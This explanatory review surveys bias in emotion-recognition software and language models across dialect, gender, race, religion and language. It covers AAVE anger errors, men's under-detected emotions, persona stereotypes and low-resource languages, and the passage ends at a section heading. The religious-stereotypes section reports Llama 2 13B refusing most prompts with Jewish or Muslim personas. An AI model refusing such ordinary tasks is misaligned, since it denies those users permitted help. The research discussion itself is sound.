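Researchers sometimes use emotion recognition to map the mood of a city. Dorn and colleagues did this for neighbourhoods in Los Angeles and compared each one's predicted emotions with its census data. The share of African American residents had a correlation of 0.27 with predicted anger and −0.10 with predicted joy. For the share of White residents, the correlations were −0.51 and 0.27. These are medians across systems, including small models that matched human labels poorly. They exclude GPT-4o-mini and Latimer, which the researchers ran on only 2,500 tweets to save money.

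The error rates make it likely that the correlations are at least partly spurious, but the correlations alone can't prove this because people in some neighbourhoods may really have posted angrier tweets. If nobody in the city were angry, SpanEmo would still label 25% of the General American tweets and 60% of the AAVE-dense ones as angry, based on its measured error rates. Each extra 10 percentage points of AAVE-dense tweets in a neighbourhood would therefore add 3.5 percentage points to the share labelled angry. A writer would collect false flags in the same way if a company scored their posts repeatedly.

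Latimer, which was meant to do better on this kind of writing, had slightly lower disparities than GPT-4o-mini: 2.6 against 2.8 for anger, 2.3 against 2.9 for disgust, and 3.5 against 4.0 for missed joy. With so few labelled tweets, these differences could be chance. Latimer's average F1 was slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.59. In another test, giving the language models worked examples with explanations by AAVE speakers hardly changed their average F1.

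The main limit on all these results is the small number of in-group annotators. Three people cannot represent all AAVE speakers, and only one or two of them labeled each AAVE-dense tweet (24% had one annotator). The finding about anger is more reliable than the others because the three agreed well about that emotion (kappa 0.71). The tweets are also more than a decade old and come from one county, while slang changes quickly and AAVE varies by region. A disparity of more than double is still hard to dismiss, but 25% and 60% are not reliable estimates of SpanEmo's error rates on today's posts.

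### Feelings missed in men's posts

Researchers have had far more data on gender. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) used posts from TalkLife, a social media platform where people share their emotional experiences. Everyone who posts there chooses a mood tag, such as "lonely" or "excited", which serves as a first-party label. Users can also state their gender. After selecting 16 of the 64 mood tags and removing posts that were too short or too long, the researchers had 1.7 million posts from about 147,000 men and women, written between 2011 and 2019.

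Emotion recognition could plausibly have been less accurate for either women or men. Machine learning systems often work less well for women, who tend to appear less often in training data. But earlier research had found that women express emotions more openly, while men report more difficulty describing their feelings. Smirnov and colleagues preregistered both hypotheses and their statistical tests, meaning they recorded them before the analysis. This prevents researchers from trying many tests and reporting only those that worked.

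The classifiers had different sets of labels, so the researchers converted every output to positive, negative or neutral. They then measured two kinds of error:

- valence error, where the classifier gives the opposite of the writer's own label, such as positive for a post tagged "sad"
- salience error, where it gives a neutral label to a post whose writer reported an emotion

Each error rate was the number of errors of one kind divided by the total of those errors and the correct answers. If a classifier labels a third of the sad posts negative, a third positive and a third neutral, the error rates for positive and neutral labels are both 50%, even though two thirds of the labels are wrong. Confusing one negative emotion with another, such as fear with anger, didn't count as an error.

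The preregistered tests of valence error covered nine classifiers, three word lists and six fine-tuned models. The error was significantly higher for men in all 18 combinations of classifier and sentiment (positive or negative), 43 of the 45 combinations of classifier and broad emotion, and 115 of the 144 combinations of classifier and mood tag. It was not significantly higher for women in any combination.

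Nine language models showed the same pattern, though this part of the study was exploratory. To protect users' privacy, the researchers ran the models on their own computers, which limited them to open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. It is unknown whether the much larger commercial models have the same gap.

### Whether people miss the same feelings

Since so many different classifiers had the same problem, Smirnov and colleagues suspected that it might come from the people who label the training data. They looked for it in enISEAR, a collection of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, such as feeling disgust on reading that hunters had killed a famous lion. Five annotators had read each description with the emotion word removed and chosen an emotion from a list of seven. They mislabeled men's descriptions 27.8% of the time and women's 23.6% of the time.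 The majority answer was wrong for 23.4% of men's descriptions and 18.2% of women's.

The difference in individual labels looks highly significant (p = 0.001), but that calculation treats the five labels on each sentence as independent, which they aren't. Comparing the majority answers avoids this problem, and that difference was only just significant (p = 0.047).

If people find men's feelings harder to identify, a model trained on people's labels could have the same difficulty. This probably isn't the full explanation, because word lists had the gap too, and they don't learn from labelled posts. It seems more likely that men's posts contained, on average, fewer of the cues that both people and software rely on. Men and women may also have written about different things or used the mood tags differently. The study doesn't show which of these matters most, and it covers only English posts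 on a platform dedicated to talking about feelings.

### How a detection gap becomes a false difference in mood

Researchers often use software to count how many posts in each of two groups express an emotion, then report the relative difference. If the software misses more of the emotion in one group, they can find a difference even when there is none. Smirnov and colleagues call the size of this spurious difference the bias attribution factor.

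Suppose that one group consists of women and the other of men, and that the same share f of posts in each expresses sadness. The classifier misses a share e of the women's sad posts and a larger share, e + d, of the men's. It therefore detects sadness in f(1 − e) of all the women's posts and in f(1 − e − d) of all the men's. The relative difference is:

f(1 − e) / f(1 − e − d) − 1 = (1 − e) / (1 − e − d) − 1

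Because f cancels out, the result doesn't depend on how common sadness is. If the error rate is 40% for women and 10 percentage points higher for men, then e = 0.40 and d = 0.10, and the factor is 0.60/0.50 − 1 = 0.20. If 30% of the posts in each group are sad, the software will detect sadness in 18% of the women's posts and 15% of the men's, so the women will appear to express 20% more sadness than the men.

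On TalkLife, the factor exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of classifier and mood tag, and reached about 50% at most. On average, it was highest for "excited" (24%), "furious" (17%) and "lonely" (16%), and lowest for "annoyed" and "frustrated" (both 4%). For comparison, the researchers cite earlier work that found a 20% rise in anxiety on social media after the election of a Spanish prime minister, and a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died.

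That comparison could mislead, because the factor applies to a change from a group of all women to a group of all men, or the reverse. In the example above, if the share of women on a platform rose from 50% to 70%, the share of sad posts the software detected would rise from 55% to 57%, increasing apparent sadness by less than 4%. The formula also leaves out false positives, which reduce the relative difference. If the software wrongly marked 5% of the other posts as sad in both groups, it would label 21.5% of women's posts and 18.5% of men's posts as sad, a difference of 16% instead of 20%.

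Gender alone is therefore unlikely to explain a sudden jump in sadness across a whole country. It is more likely to mislead researchers when they compare groups with very different proportions of men and women, such as nurses and firefighters.

### Race and signs of depression

Older research examines whether language can reveal depression. Depression is a condition, not an emotion, but software that detects it relies on cues similar to those used in emotion recognition, including negative words and frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether these cues work equally well for Black and White Americans. They recruited 868 people, half Black and half White, with similar ages and genders in both groups. Participants shared their Facebook posts and completed a standard depression questionnaire.

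White participants with more severe depression used "I" words more often, but Black participants with more severe depression did not. The same was true of several groups of words expressing self-criticism, worthlessness and not belonging. A model trained on White participants' posts produced scores that correlated with the questionnaire at 0.39 for other White participants but only 0.13 for Black participants. Squaring these correlations shows that the model accounts for about 15% of the variation in severity among White participants and less than 2% among Black participants.

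Training a model on Black participants' posts didn't help. Its correlation was still lower for Black participants (0.13) than for White ones (0.20). Rai and colleagues suggested that depression might not show in Black people's language, or that it might show in ways the study hadn't measured, such as other kinds of words or tone of voice.

De Freitas (2024) and Wang (2024) both warned against the first explanation in replies published in the same journal. In *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas pointed out that Facebook posts are public. People who face prejudice may keep such feelings for private conversations, so the results may reflect what people share on Facebook more than how Black people express depression. In *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang discussed the model that did better on White participants than on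 the Black participants it was trained on. Models usually do best on data like their training data, and Wang argued that the paper left out details needed to explain the result, such as the sizes of the training and test sets. Both also criticised the use of BERT when stronger models were available, and Wang noted that the researchers had not fine-tuned it, which would probably have improved its predictions.

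These are good reasons to doubt that Black people's writing shows no signs of depression. They are a weaker defense of the software, because a company that scores public posts with a similar model would face the same problem whatever its cause.

The questionnaire is another possible source of error. In *Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups*, a study of volunteers in the UK Biobank health project, a different standard questionnaire was less likely to detect depression in Black and Asian participants with a history of it than in White ones. Black participants had about half the odds of reporting prolonged sadness that White participants had. If the questionnaire used by Rai and colleagues has a similar weakness, some of the model's apparent errors may be errors in the questionnaire scores it was meant to predict.

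Nobody seems to have repeated the Facebook study directly. The nearest later test, *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025), used transcripts of clinical interviews. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a system's success rates on depressed and non-depressed people, so guessing scores 0.5. MentalRoBERTa, a fine-tuned model, scored 0.75 for White participants, 0.71 for Black participants and 0.50 for Hispanic participants. GPT-4o-mini, given one example, did best for Black participants, scoring 0.84, compared with 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for White participants.

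This is some evidence that the low scores for Black participants in 2024 were not inevitable. But only nine of the Black participants and three of the Hispanic participants were depressed, so one person could change the detection rate by 11 percentage points for Black participants and 33 for Hispanic participants. Interviewers also ask about people's lives, which gives a model much more information than a Facebook post does. In related research, *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* found that the relationship between some speech and language measures and some symptoms differed by race, mainly between White participants and everyone else, but not by gender.

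### Why too much anger and too little feeling can both be true

A classifier can have high rates of both false positives and false negatives, because the two kinds of error come from different posts. For example, it may find too much anger in posts written in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and too little emotion in men's posts.

A Black man might tease a friend with a swear word in one post and write "another long night" in a later one, when he feels lonely. A classifier might label the first post angry because swearing usually accompanies anger elsewhere, and the second neutral because it contains hardly any emotional cue. Both labels would be wrong, but averaged over the day, his posts would seem to contain about the right amount of negative emotion.

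The studies could also detect only some kinds of error. Every post that Smirnov and colleagues analysed had an emotional mood tag, so without neutral posts they could show that software missed men's emotions, but not whether it also detected emotions that weren't there. Dorn and colleagues could measure both missed emotions and false positives, and found that the systems that over-reported anger in AAVE also missed joy. Rai and colleagues reported correlations, which measure how well a model ranks people by the severity of their depression. A correlation near zero means that the ranking is poor, but doesn't show whether the model overestimates or underestimates depression.

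The labels also differ, since Dorn and colleagues compared software with what in-group readers perceived, while Smirnov and colleagues compared it with the mood that writers reported. A man's sadness may be undetectable from his text, in which case better annotators wouldn't help. Misreadings of banter are easier to fix, because AAVE speakers can often recognise the banter from the text.

The dialect study didn't break its results down by gender, and the TalkLife study didn't break them down by race or dialect. Adding the two disparities together wouldn't give a reliable error rate for Black men, because the combined effect could be larger or smaller than the sum. The software made all of these errors from the text alone, without being told who the writer was. A name or a stated identity can introduce a separate bias.

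### Groups too small to test

TalkLife lets people identify as nonbinary or enter their own gender, but Smirnov and colleagues left these users out because they were too few for statistical analysis. Li and colleagues had the same problem when they compared writers with readers. There is slight evidence that findings about men and women may not apply to people of other genders. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*, a study of counselling chats with children and adolescents, found that users who identified as "diverse" and female users both used "I" words more often than male users did. This difference in writing style doesn't show whether a classifier would make more mistakes.

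Older writers are missing for a similar reason. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* examined how young adults describe events in their own lives and called for tests on middle-aged and older people. Such tests matter because emotional wellbeing and rates of depression change with age. Different generations may also use the same words and punctuation to express different feelings, so a classifier trained mostly on young people's posts could misread an older person's.

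None of the studies of dialect, gender or race described here reports error rates for neurodivergent writers, such as autistic people or people with ADHD. If difficulty putting feelings into words partly explains the results for men, it could affect anyone who has that difficulty, but this is an untested guess. The studies also leave out many racial and ethnic groups. Dorn and colleagues compared only two varieties of English, and they suggest studying Chicano English next, which overlaps with AAVE in Los Angeles.

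Even a large dataset may contain too few people from a group to measure the group's error rate precisely. Suppose a developer has 50 posts by nonbinary writers that express no anger, and the system marks five of them as angry. The measured false positive rate is 10%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. If the rate for everyone else is 10%, the developer can't tell whether the system makes this error more often, less often or equally often for nonbinary writers.

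A small group's higher error rate barely changes the overall score. If a group writes 2% of the posts that aren't angry, doubling its false positive rate from 10% to 20% raises the overall rate from 10% to only 10.2%. To find such a difference, researchers would have to recruit members of the group deliberately, as Rai and colleagues did when they matched equal numbers of Black and White participants.

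## Stereotypes triggered by names and stated identities

Emotion recognition software can also treat people differently when the wording is exactly the same. To test for this, researchers keep a sentence fixed and change only a name, a pronoun or a stated identity:

- "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking."
- "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking."

The sentences are equally sad, so a system that scores sadness from 0 to 1 should give them the same score. If it gives the first 0.72 and the second 0.70 (invented numbers), the name must have caused the difference, because nothing else changed. One pair is weak evidence of demographic bias, since the difference might come from the other meaning of "ebony", a kind of wood. Researchers therefore test many names in many sentences and check whether the scores differ consistently.

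### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, created the first benchmark of this kind for emotion and sentiment systems. Their Equity Evaluation Corpus has 11 sentence templates. Seven contain an emotion word, as in the example above, and four are neutral, such as "I saw [person] in the market". The [person] slot takes one of 40 first names, half of them common among African Americans and half among European Americans, or one of 20 phrases such as "my mother" and "my father". Each of the seven emotional templates takes 20 emotion words, so the corpus has 7 × 60 × 20 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences.

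The researchers added these sentences to the test data of a 2018 competition in which 50 teams built systems to score the emotions in tweets. The teams didn't learn what the extra sentences were for until the competition was over. They made 219 submissions, each scoring one emotion or overall valence. This is how many submissions gave consistently higher scores to one set of names:

| Score | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
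|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Valence (pleasantness) | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Differences by gender were almost as common. Joy scores were higher for sentences about women in 25 submissions and for sentences about men in 8. Fear scores were higher for sentences about men in 23 submissions and for sentences about women in 12. Anger scores were more often higher for sentences about women.

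These differences were frequent but mostly small. Among submissions that consistently gave higher scores to sentences with one set of names, the average difference was about 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. The average gender difference was below 0.03, though the scores for one pair of sentences differed by 0.34. If a company flags every post with an anger score above 0.5, a shift of 0.01 matters only for posts very close to that threshold, but a shift of 0.34 could get a fairly calm post flagged.

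Submissions with no significant difference between genders could still be sensitive to gender. Their anger scores changed by 0.04 on average when the gender in a sentence changed, more than twice as much as those of submissions with a significant difference, but the changes went in both directions and cancelled out. Most of the submissions with no significant difference also did poorly on ordinary tweets.

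Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't have enough information about the systems to find the cause. A simple system they trained only on the competition's tweets gave slightly higher anger, fear and sadness scores to sentences with European American names, the opposite of the usual pattern. So the other systems probably picked up the usual pattern at least partly from something else, such as word lists or language models trained on other text.

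### Angry men and sad women

Large language models let researchers ask more directly what a man or a woman would feel in a given situation. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) used 7,586 events from ISEAR, an older survey in which people from 37 countries described times when they had felt each of seven emotions. One woman, describing a time she had felt anger, wrote, "When I had a serious argument with a dear person." Llama 2 7B labelled this event as sadness when prompted to answer as a woman and as anger when prompted to answer as a man.

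The researchers tested three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4, all from 2023. Altogether, the models attributed anger to men 13,173 times and to women 7,042 times, and sadness to men 6,886 times and to women 10,635 times. The gap was largest in the Llama 2 models and smaller in GPT-4 and Mistral 7B. The models still often gave both genders the same answer. When they attributed anger to a man, they also attributed it to a woman in 53% of cases.

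To see whether these differences reflected real ones, the researchers compared Llama 2 13B's answers with the emotions people had reported. They published its precision and recall. Dividing recall by precision shows how often the model chose an emotion relative to how often people reported it, so a value of 1 means equally often:

| | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Answering as a man | 1.8 | 1.0 |
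| Answering as a woman | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The model chose anger for men almost twice as often as it should have, and sadness for women more than twice as often.

### Religious stereotypes

Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Divine LLaMAs*, repeated the experiment with personas such as "cultural Catholic" and "devout Muslim". All seven models tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists. Llama 3 8B often gave Jewish personas the emotion "kvetch", a Yiddish word for complaining. For Hindus, the Llama 2 models often answered "ahimsa", the principle of nonviolence, while the Llama 3 models often answered "krodha", or wrath. These are close to opposites, so it is unlikely that both model families had learned what Hindus typically feel.

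Llama 2 13B refused to answer 56% of the prompts with Jewish personas and 32% of those with Muslim ones, but almost none of those with non-religious ones. Its developers may have meant to prevent offensive answers, but a chatbot that behaved this way would be less useful to Jewish and Muslim users. Llama 3 70B almost never refused, and GPT-4o never did. GPT-4o also showed only small differences between religions, except for Buddhists.

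### Personas with several identities

Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of gender, race and income in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o to write 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words without using the word itself. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, then completed sentences such as "As a Black woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is".

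Without a persona, Llama chose the intended emotion word 15.2% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 87.1% when the researchers merged the words into six groups: love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear. Accuracy was lower for female personas than for male ones, for Black personas than for White ones, and for low-income personas than for high-income ones. It was lowest for personas of low-income Black women.

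Llama's errors varied with the identity it adopted. When it answered as a low-income White man, 81% of the scenarios it labelled as anger and 57% of those it labelled as fear were meant to show those emotions. When it answered as a low-income Black woman, the figures were 75% and 46%. As a physically disabled person, it answered "frustration" for more than a quarter of all the scenarios.

The main weakness of this test is that a model wrote the scenarios. The "correct" answer is only the word that the researchers gave GPT-4o. A scenario written for "optimism" might suit "hope" equally well, but Llama would get no credit for "hope", which probably explains part of the 15.2%. GPT-4o might also have written a frightening scenario when asked for a surprising one, as Okawa and colleagues acknowledge. No low-income Black woman wrote, experienced or labelled any of these scenarios. The accuracy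 figures therefore show how far a persona moved Llama from the intended answer, not how well Llama would understand such a woman.

The researchers also gave 135 of the scenarios to 60 people. Black participants were more likely to read fear as anger, as Llama was when it answered as a Black person. But women were more accurate than men, the reverse of Llama's result. Only 16 participants were Black and two were Asian, so the study provides little evidence about how either group reads emotions.

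### Newer models

Tests on newer models have had mixed results. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano personas such as "25-year-old Black male". The models rated how each persona would react to 600 news headlines on six scales, including happy to unhappy and calm to angry. Some prompts also labelled the headline as true or false.

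Of the 84 statistically significant differences between Black and White personas, 82 showed more negative reactions from the Black persona. The median odds ratio was about 0.6. At that ratio, if a White persona had a 50% chance of a neutral or positive reaction, a Black persona would have about a 38% chance. Both exceptions came from Claude Haiku 4.5 when the prompt said that the headline was false, a condition in which most of its ratings hardly depended on the persona.

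*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence of gender bias. The researchers took 1,000 captions describing people in photographs, swapped the gender in each, and asked six models to choose from 26 emotions. Only four of the 155 combinations of model and emotion showed a significant difference between men and women, and chance alone would produce about eight. GPT-5 mini had none, and no model linked anger to either gender. But the researchers compared only the totals for each emotion. If swapping the gender changed anger to sadness in one caption and sadness to anger in another, the totals would stay the same.

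The type of question may partly explain the contrast with the earlier gender study. A caption describes where someone is and what they are doing, which probably leaves less room for a stereotype than an instruction to answer as a man. None of these tests covers the largest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those models still have the problem.

### What the tests can show about real users

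Swapping identities shows that a name or label affects the output, but not which output is right. The heartbreaking conversation with Ebony is invented, so there is no true sadness score to compare with. The test can't measure an error rate for Black users or detect errors that arise without any mention of identity, such as those Smirnov and colleagues found in men's posts.

It also matters whose identity changes. Ebony is someone the writer mentions. In the ISEAR experiments, the model played the person in the situation, while in the Llama 3.1 experiment it played someone judging a situation. When a company scores a customer's message together with the customer's name, the identity belongs to the writer. The most relevant test for that company would use its own prompts and real messages, and change only the customer's name.

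The bias a test finds may depend on which cue it uses to signal identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect and explicitly stated identities across three models and three tasks, none of which involved labelling emotions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the direction of the racial difference depended on the cue. The result from a single cue would have differed from the majority result across cues about a third of the time for race and almost a quarter of the time for gender.

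Some tests find no significant effect of names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Whether the model rated or ranked the applicants mattered about as much as their demographics. A developer who finds no difference using names has therefore ruled out only one form of bias.

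### Telling a real difference from a stereotype

Some group differences in emotion may be real, and ignoring them could then make a system less accurate. There is some evidence that groups express themselves differently, though this doesn't necessarily mean they feel differently. In *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026), GPT-4o guessed the gender of people who had written reviews. It was right 62% of the time when the prompt drew its attention to emotion, and 70% of the time when its explanation cited emotion or style. But it mistook 62% of the men for women, so emotional style was a poor guide to any one person's gender.

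Labels from outside observers can't settle the question, because the observers may share the stereotype. Herbert and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment in which people who watched identical reactions from infants tended to call the reaction anger if they thought the infant was a boy and fear if they thought it was a girl.

First-party labels, which come from the people who felt the emotions, are better evidence. If men and women who describe similar events report different emotions, the difference may be real, and the gap in a model's predictions should be no larger than the gap in their reports. Llama 2 13B failed a version of this check on the ISEAR events. But the ISEAR survey asked people for an example of each emotion, so it can't show whether men get angry more often in daily life. That would require asking people what they feel at random moments, and even then some men might find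 it easier to admit to anger than to sadness.

In two studies, telling models about a writer's identity did not reliably make their labels more accurate. When Li and colleagues gave models the age, gender and race of each post's author, accuracy barely changed. In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, label ISEAR events from 15 countries. Telling a model to answer as someone from the writer's country improved accuracy for some countries but not for others.

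The gap that AlDahoul and colleagues found was about as large in headlines about race, immigration or policing as in other headlines. The median odds ratio was 0.61 for the 42 headlines on those subjects and 0.59 for the other 558. Black readers might have good reason to react more negatively to news about policing, for example, but that would not explain a similar gap in unrelated headlines. This suggests that the models associate Black people with negative emotions in general, although the study had no reactions from real readers for comparison.

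Even a real difference between groups can become a stereotype when a system reports only the most likely emotion. In an invented example, 52% of men and 48% of women feel angry after a certain kind of argument, and everyone else feels sad. A system given only these figures and a person's gender would label every man angry and every woman sad. It would be right 52% of the time, slightly better than guessing, but it would turn a 4-point gap in anger into a 100-point gap and mislabel every angry woman.

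## Missing languages and cultural differences in emotion

Nearly all the tests described so far used English text. In other languages, a system can fail in two ways. It may have been trained on too little of the language to process the words correctly. Or it may get the literal meaning right but misjudge the writer's feelings, because people in that culture show or interpret emotions differently. More training text should help a system that can't process a post in Yoruba, but it may not help one that processes a Japanese post correctly and then judges the writer's feelings by how Americans would react.

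### Languages with little data

Africa and Asia have more than 4,000 languages, but few have any data for emotion recognition. Muhammad and colleagues created BRIGHTER, a collection of labelled texts in 28 languages from seven families, to fill part of this gap. About 15 to 17 of these languages could count as low-resource, meaning they have little digital text or labelled data.

The researchers gave five open language models, released between 2023 and early 2025, eight labelled examples each and asked them to label the rest. The same datasets, plus four from the Horn of Africa, then served for the SemEval-2025 competition. In one part of it, teams could train their systems on labelled texts in the language of the test. In another, they could use labelled texts only from other languages. These are some of the best macro-F1 scores from both studies:

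| | Best of the five prompted models | Best team, with training data in the language | Best team, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Russian | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| English | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Hausa | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Swahili | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Yoruba | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
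| Emakhuwa | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

In the 2025 competition, the team that came first in 20 of 28 languages combined the answers of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and three smaller models, two of which it had fine-tuned. In Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, the best team scored 0.62, while the fine-tuned classifier that Muhammad and colleagues supplied as a baseline scored 0.13. Low-resource languages don't always have low scores. The best Amharic system scored 0.77, slightly more than the best German one. But the best system for Emakhuwa, a language of northern Mozambique, scored only 0.33, and a program that ignored the text would have scored 0.16.

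The scores also depend on the texts themselves. Annotators wrote most of the Hindi sentences to convey an emotion, and close to 80% of the Hindi test sentences have a single label, so Hindi's high scores don't prove that models understand Hindi better than English. Emakhuwa and Mozambican Portuguese allow a fairer comparison, because the Emakhuwa texts are checked translations of the Portuguese ones. On this nearly identical content, the best prompted model scored 0.40 in Portuguese and 0.20 in Emakhuwa. Some of this gap could come from emotional cues lost in translation, but most is probably due to the models' poor knowledge of Emakhuwa.

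When a language lacks data, researchers often use data from related languages. Muhammad and colleagues trained five multilingual classifiers on all the languages in a family except one, then tested them on the one left out. This worked for Swedish, where the best classifier scored 0.51 after training on other Germanic languages, about the same as the best prompted model. It worked worst for the Niger-Congo family, which includes Yoruba, Igbo, Swahili and isiZulu. The best scores were 0.12 for Yoruba and 0.13 for Emakhuwa, though isiXhosa reached 0.31. Most of these languages lack data themselves, so combining them provides little to train on. The web text used to pre-train one of the classifiers also contained no Igbo, Yoruba or Emakhuwa.

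Relatedness can also be a poor guide to which training languages will help. For Nigerian Pidgin, the researchers trained the classifiers on Swahili and Yoruba, although Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, and one classifier scored 0.01. In the competition, where teams could choose any other languages, the best system trained without Pidgin data scored 0.67, as high as the best system trained with it.

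The gap between languages persists in newer models. In their 2026 study of emotion and mental health, Belay and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini beat all the open models they tested, but scores across the models were lower for Amharic and Hausa than for English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Russian. GPT-5-mini dates from 2025, so the strongest models of December 2026 may do better.

### Why English instructions often work better

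Muhammad and colleagues found that the five language models they tested usually labeled emotions better when the instructions were in English than when they were in the language of the post. The advantage was especially clear in Hausa, Marathi and Emakhuwa. One exception was Algerian Arabic, where Qwen2.5 72B did better with instructions in Modern Standard Arabic.

This is probably because models learn to follow instructions mainly from English examples. When the task description and label names are in English, the model has to process Hausa only in the post itself. Small changes in wording affect scores even within English. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 0.62 and 0.66 on the English test with three versions of the same instruction.

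Writing instructions in English is therefore an easy way to improve results for a developer who has to use an existing model. But it can't make up for vocabulary the model never learned, as the scores for Emakhuwa show.

### Hidden feelings and untranslatable words

Even a model that handles a language well may not account for the speakers' display rules, the social norms about when to show, exaggerate, tone down or hide an emotion. Turdubaeva and Lee trace the idea to a 1969 paper by Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. Two people may be equally angry with their managers, but one complains openly while the other writes a polite question.

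*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* describes a workplace scene in which a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying what is wrong with it, and the junior colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The correct label was aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models chose grievance. That label correctly identifies the junior colleague as unhappy but confuses restrained resistance with hurt.

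*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) also compares models' scores on apparent and hidden emotions. In Chinese, GPT-5's score fell from 67 out of 100 on apparent emotions to 58 on hidden ones, while Claude's fell from 67 to 48. In English, no model scored above 38 on hidden emotions. It isn't clear how much of the extra drop in English is due to the models and how much is due to wording that sounds less pointed outside Chinese.

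The emotion labels can also cause errors, because some languages have no exact word for them. Tahitian has no direct word for sadness, and Amharic has no exact term for surprise, yet the SemEval competition, which included Amharic, used surprise as a label. Annotators can use an approximate translation or a definition, but they may apply the label differently from English speakers. A model that learned "surprise" from English would then mislabel some Amharic posts even if it interpreted their meaning correctly.

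Words with a dictionary equivalent can be more misleading than words without one, because the difference in meaning is easy to miss. Research has found that English speakers place "frustration" close to anger, which leads people to confront others, while its Spanish and French equivalents are closer to sadness and discouragement, which make people withdraw. Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026), in *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, looked for this difference inside three small open language models. They collected posts in which people named their own feelings, averaged each model's internal representation of each emotion word across up to 20 posts, and compared the averages to see which words were most alike.

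In Qwen3 8B, the five words closest to "frustrated" were "annoyed", "irritated", "upset", "angry" and "furious". The closest to the Spanish "frustrado" were words for discouraged, desperate, distressed, annoyed and disappointed. So the model had learned something about how the two words differ, although this doesn't show that the difference would affect how it labels a post. A company could still lose the distinction by counting every frustrated customer as angry. That would be roughly right for its English-speaking customers, but would count many discouraged Spanish-speaking ones as angry.

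### The same situations in six countries

In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared how people in different countries expect to feel in the same situations. They wrote 400 questions in English, such as how you would feel if you didn't tip a waiter, and had them translated into Arabic, Amharic, German, Hindi and Spanish. At least five people in each of six countries chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral for each question, and the majority answer became that country's label. Because the questions ask about the annotators' own reactions, the benchmark tests whether a model can predict how people would feel rather than whether it can read emotion in a post.

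These are some of the labels, with the answers that GPT-4 gave when told which country it lived in:

| | US | UAE | Germany | Ethiopia | India | Mexico | GPT-4, for every country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You don't tip the waiter | guilt | neutral | neutral | guilt | guilt | guilt | guilt |
| Someone insults someone's religion | neutral | anger | neutral | anger | neutral | anger | anger |
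| Someone wears black to a wedding | sadness | neutral | neutral | anger | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| Your parents arrange your marriage without your input | anger | anger | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | anger |
| A medical school accepts you | joy | joy | neutral | joy | joy | joy | joy |

GPT-4's answers are reasonable for some people, but in each of these examples it gave the same answer for all six countries. Across all 400 questions, the rate at which two countries' labels agreed ranged from 29% (Germany and India) to 55% (Germany and the UAE, and Ethiopia and the UAE).

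These percentages don't measure the distance between cultures. Germany and the UAE appear similar mostly because both sets of annotators often chose "neutral". That was the German label for 87% of the questions and the UAE label for 58%. If the two countries' labels were independent, both would be neutral for about 0.87 × 0.58 = 50% of the questions. Their 55% agreement is therefore barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of at most 0.09.

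The German labels also may not reflect how most Germans would feel. Most would presumably be pleased to get into medical school and unhappy about a marriage arranged without their input, but the label for both is "neutral". The German annotators may have understood the task differently or been more reluctant to name an emotion in a survey. Belay and colleagues didn't ask a second group of people in each country to label the questions, so the percentages don't show how much two groups from the same country would differ.

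This affects the models' scores too. Ministral 8B had the highest accuracy on the German questions, 72%, when it received them in German along with the country's name. A program that always answered "neutral" would have reached 87%. In the UAE, the best model scored 61%, and always answering "neutral" would have scored 58%.

### Telling the model which country it is in

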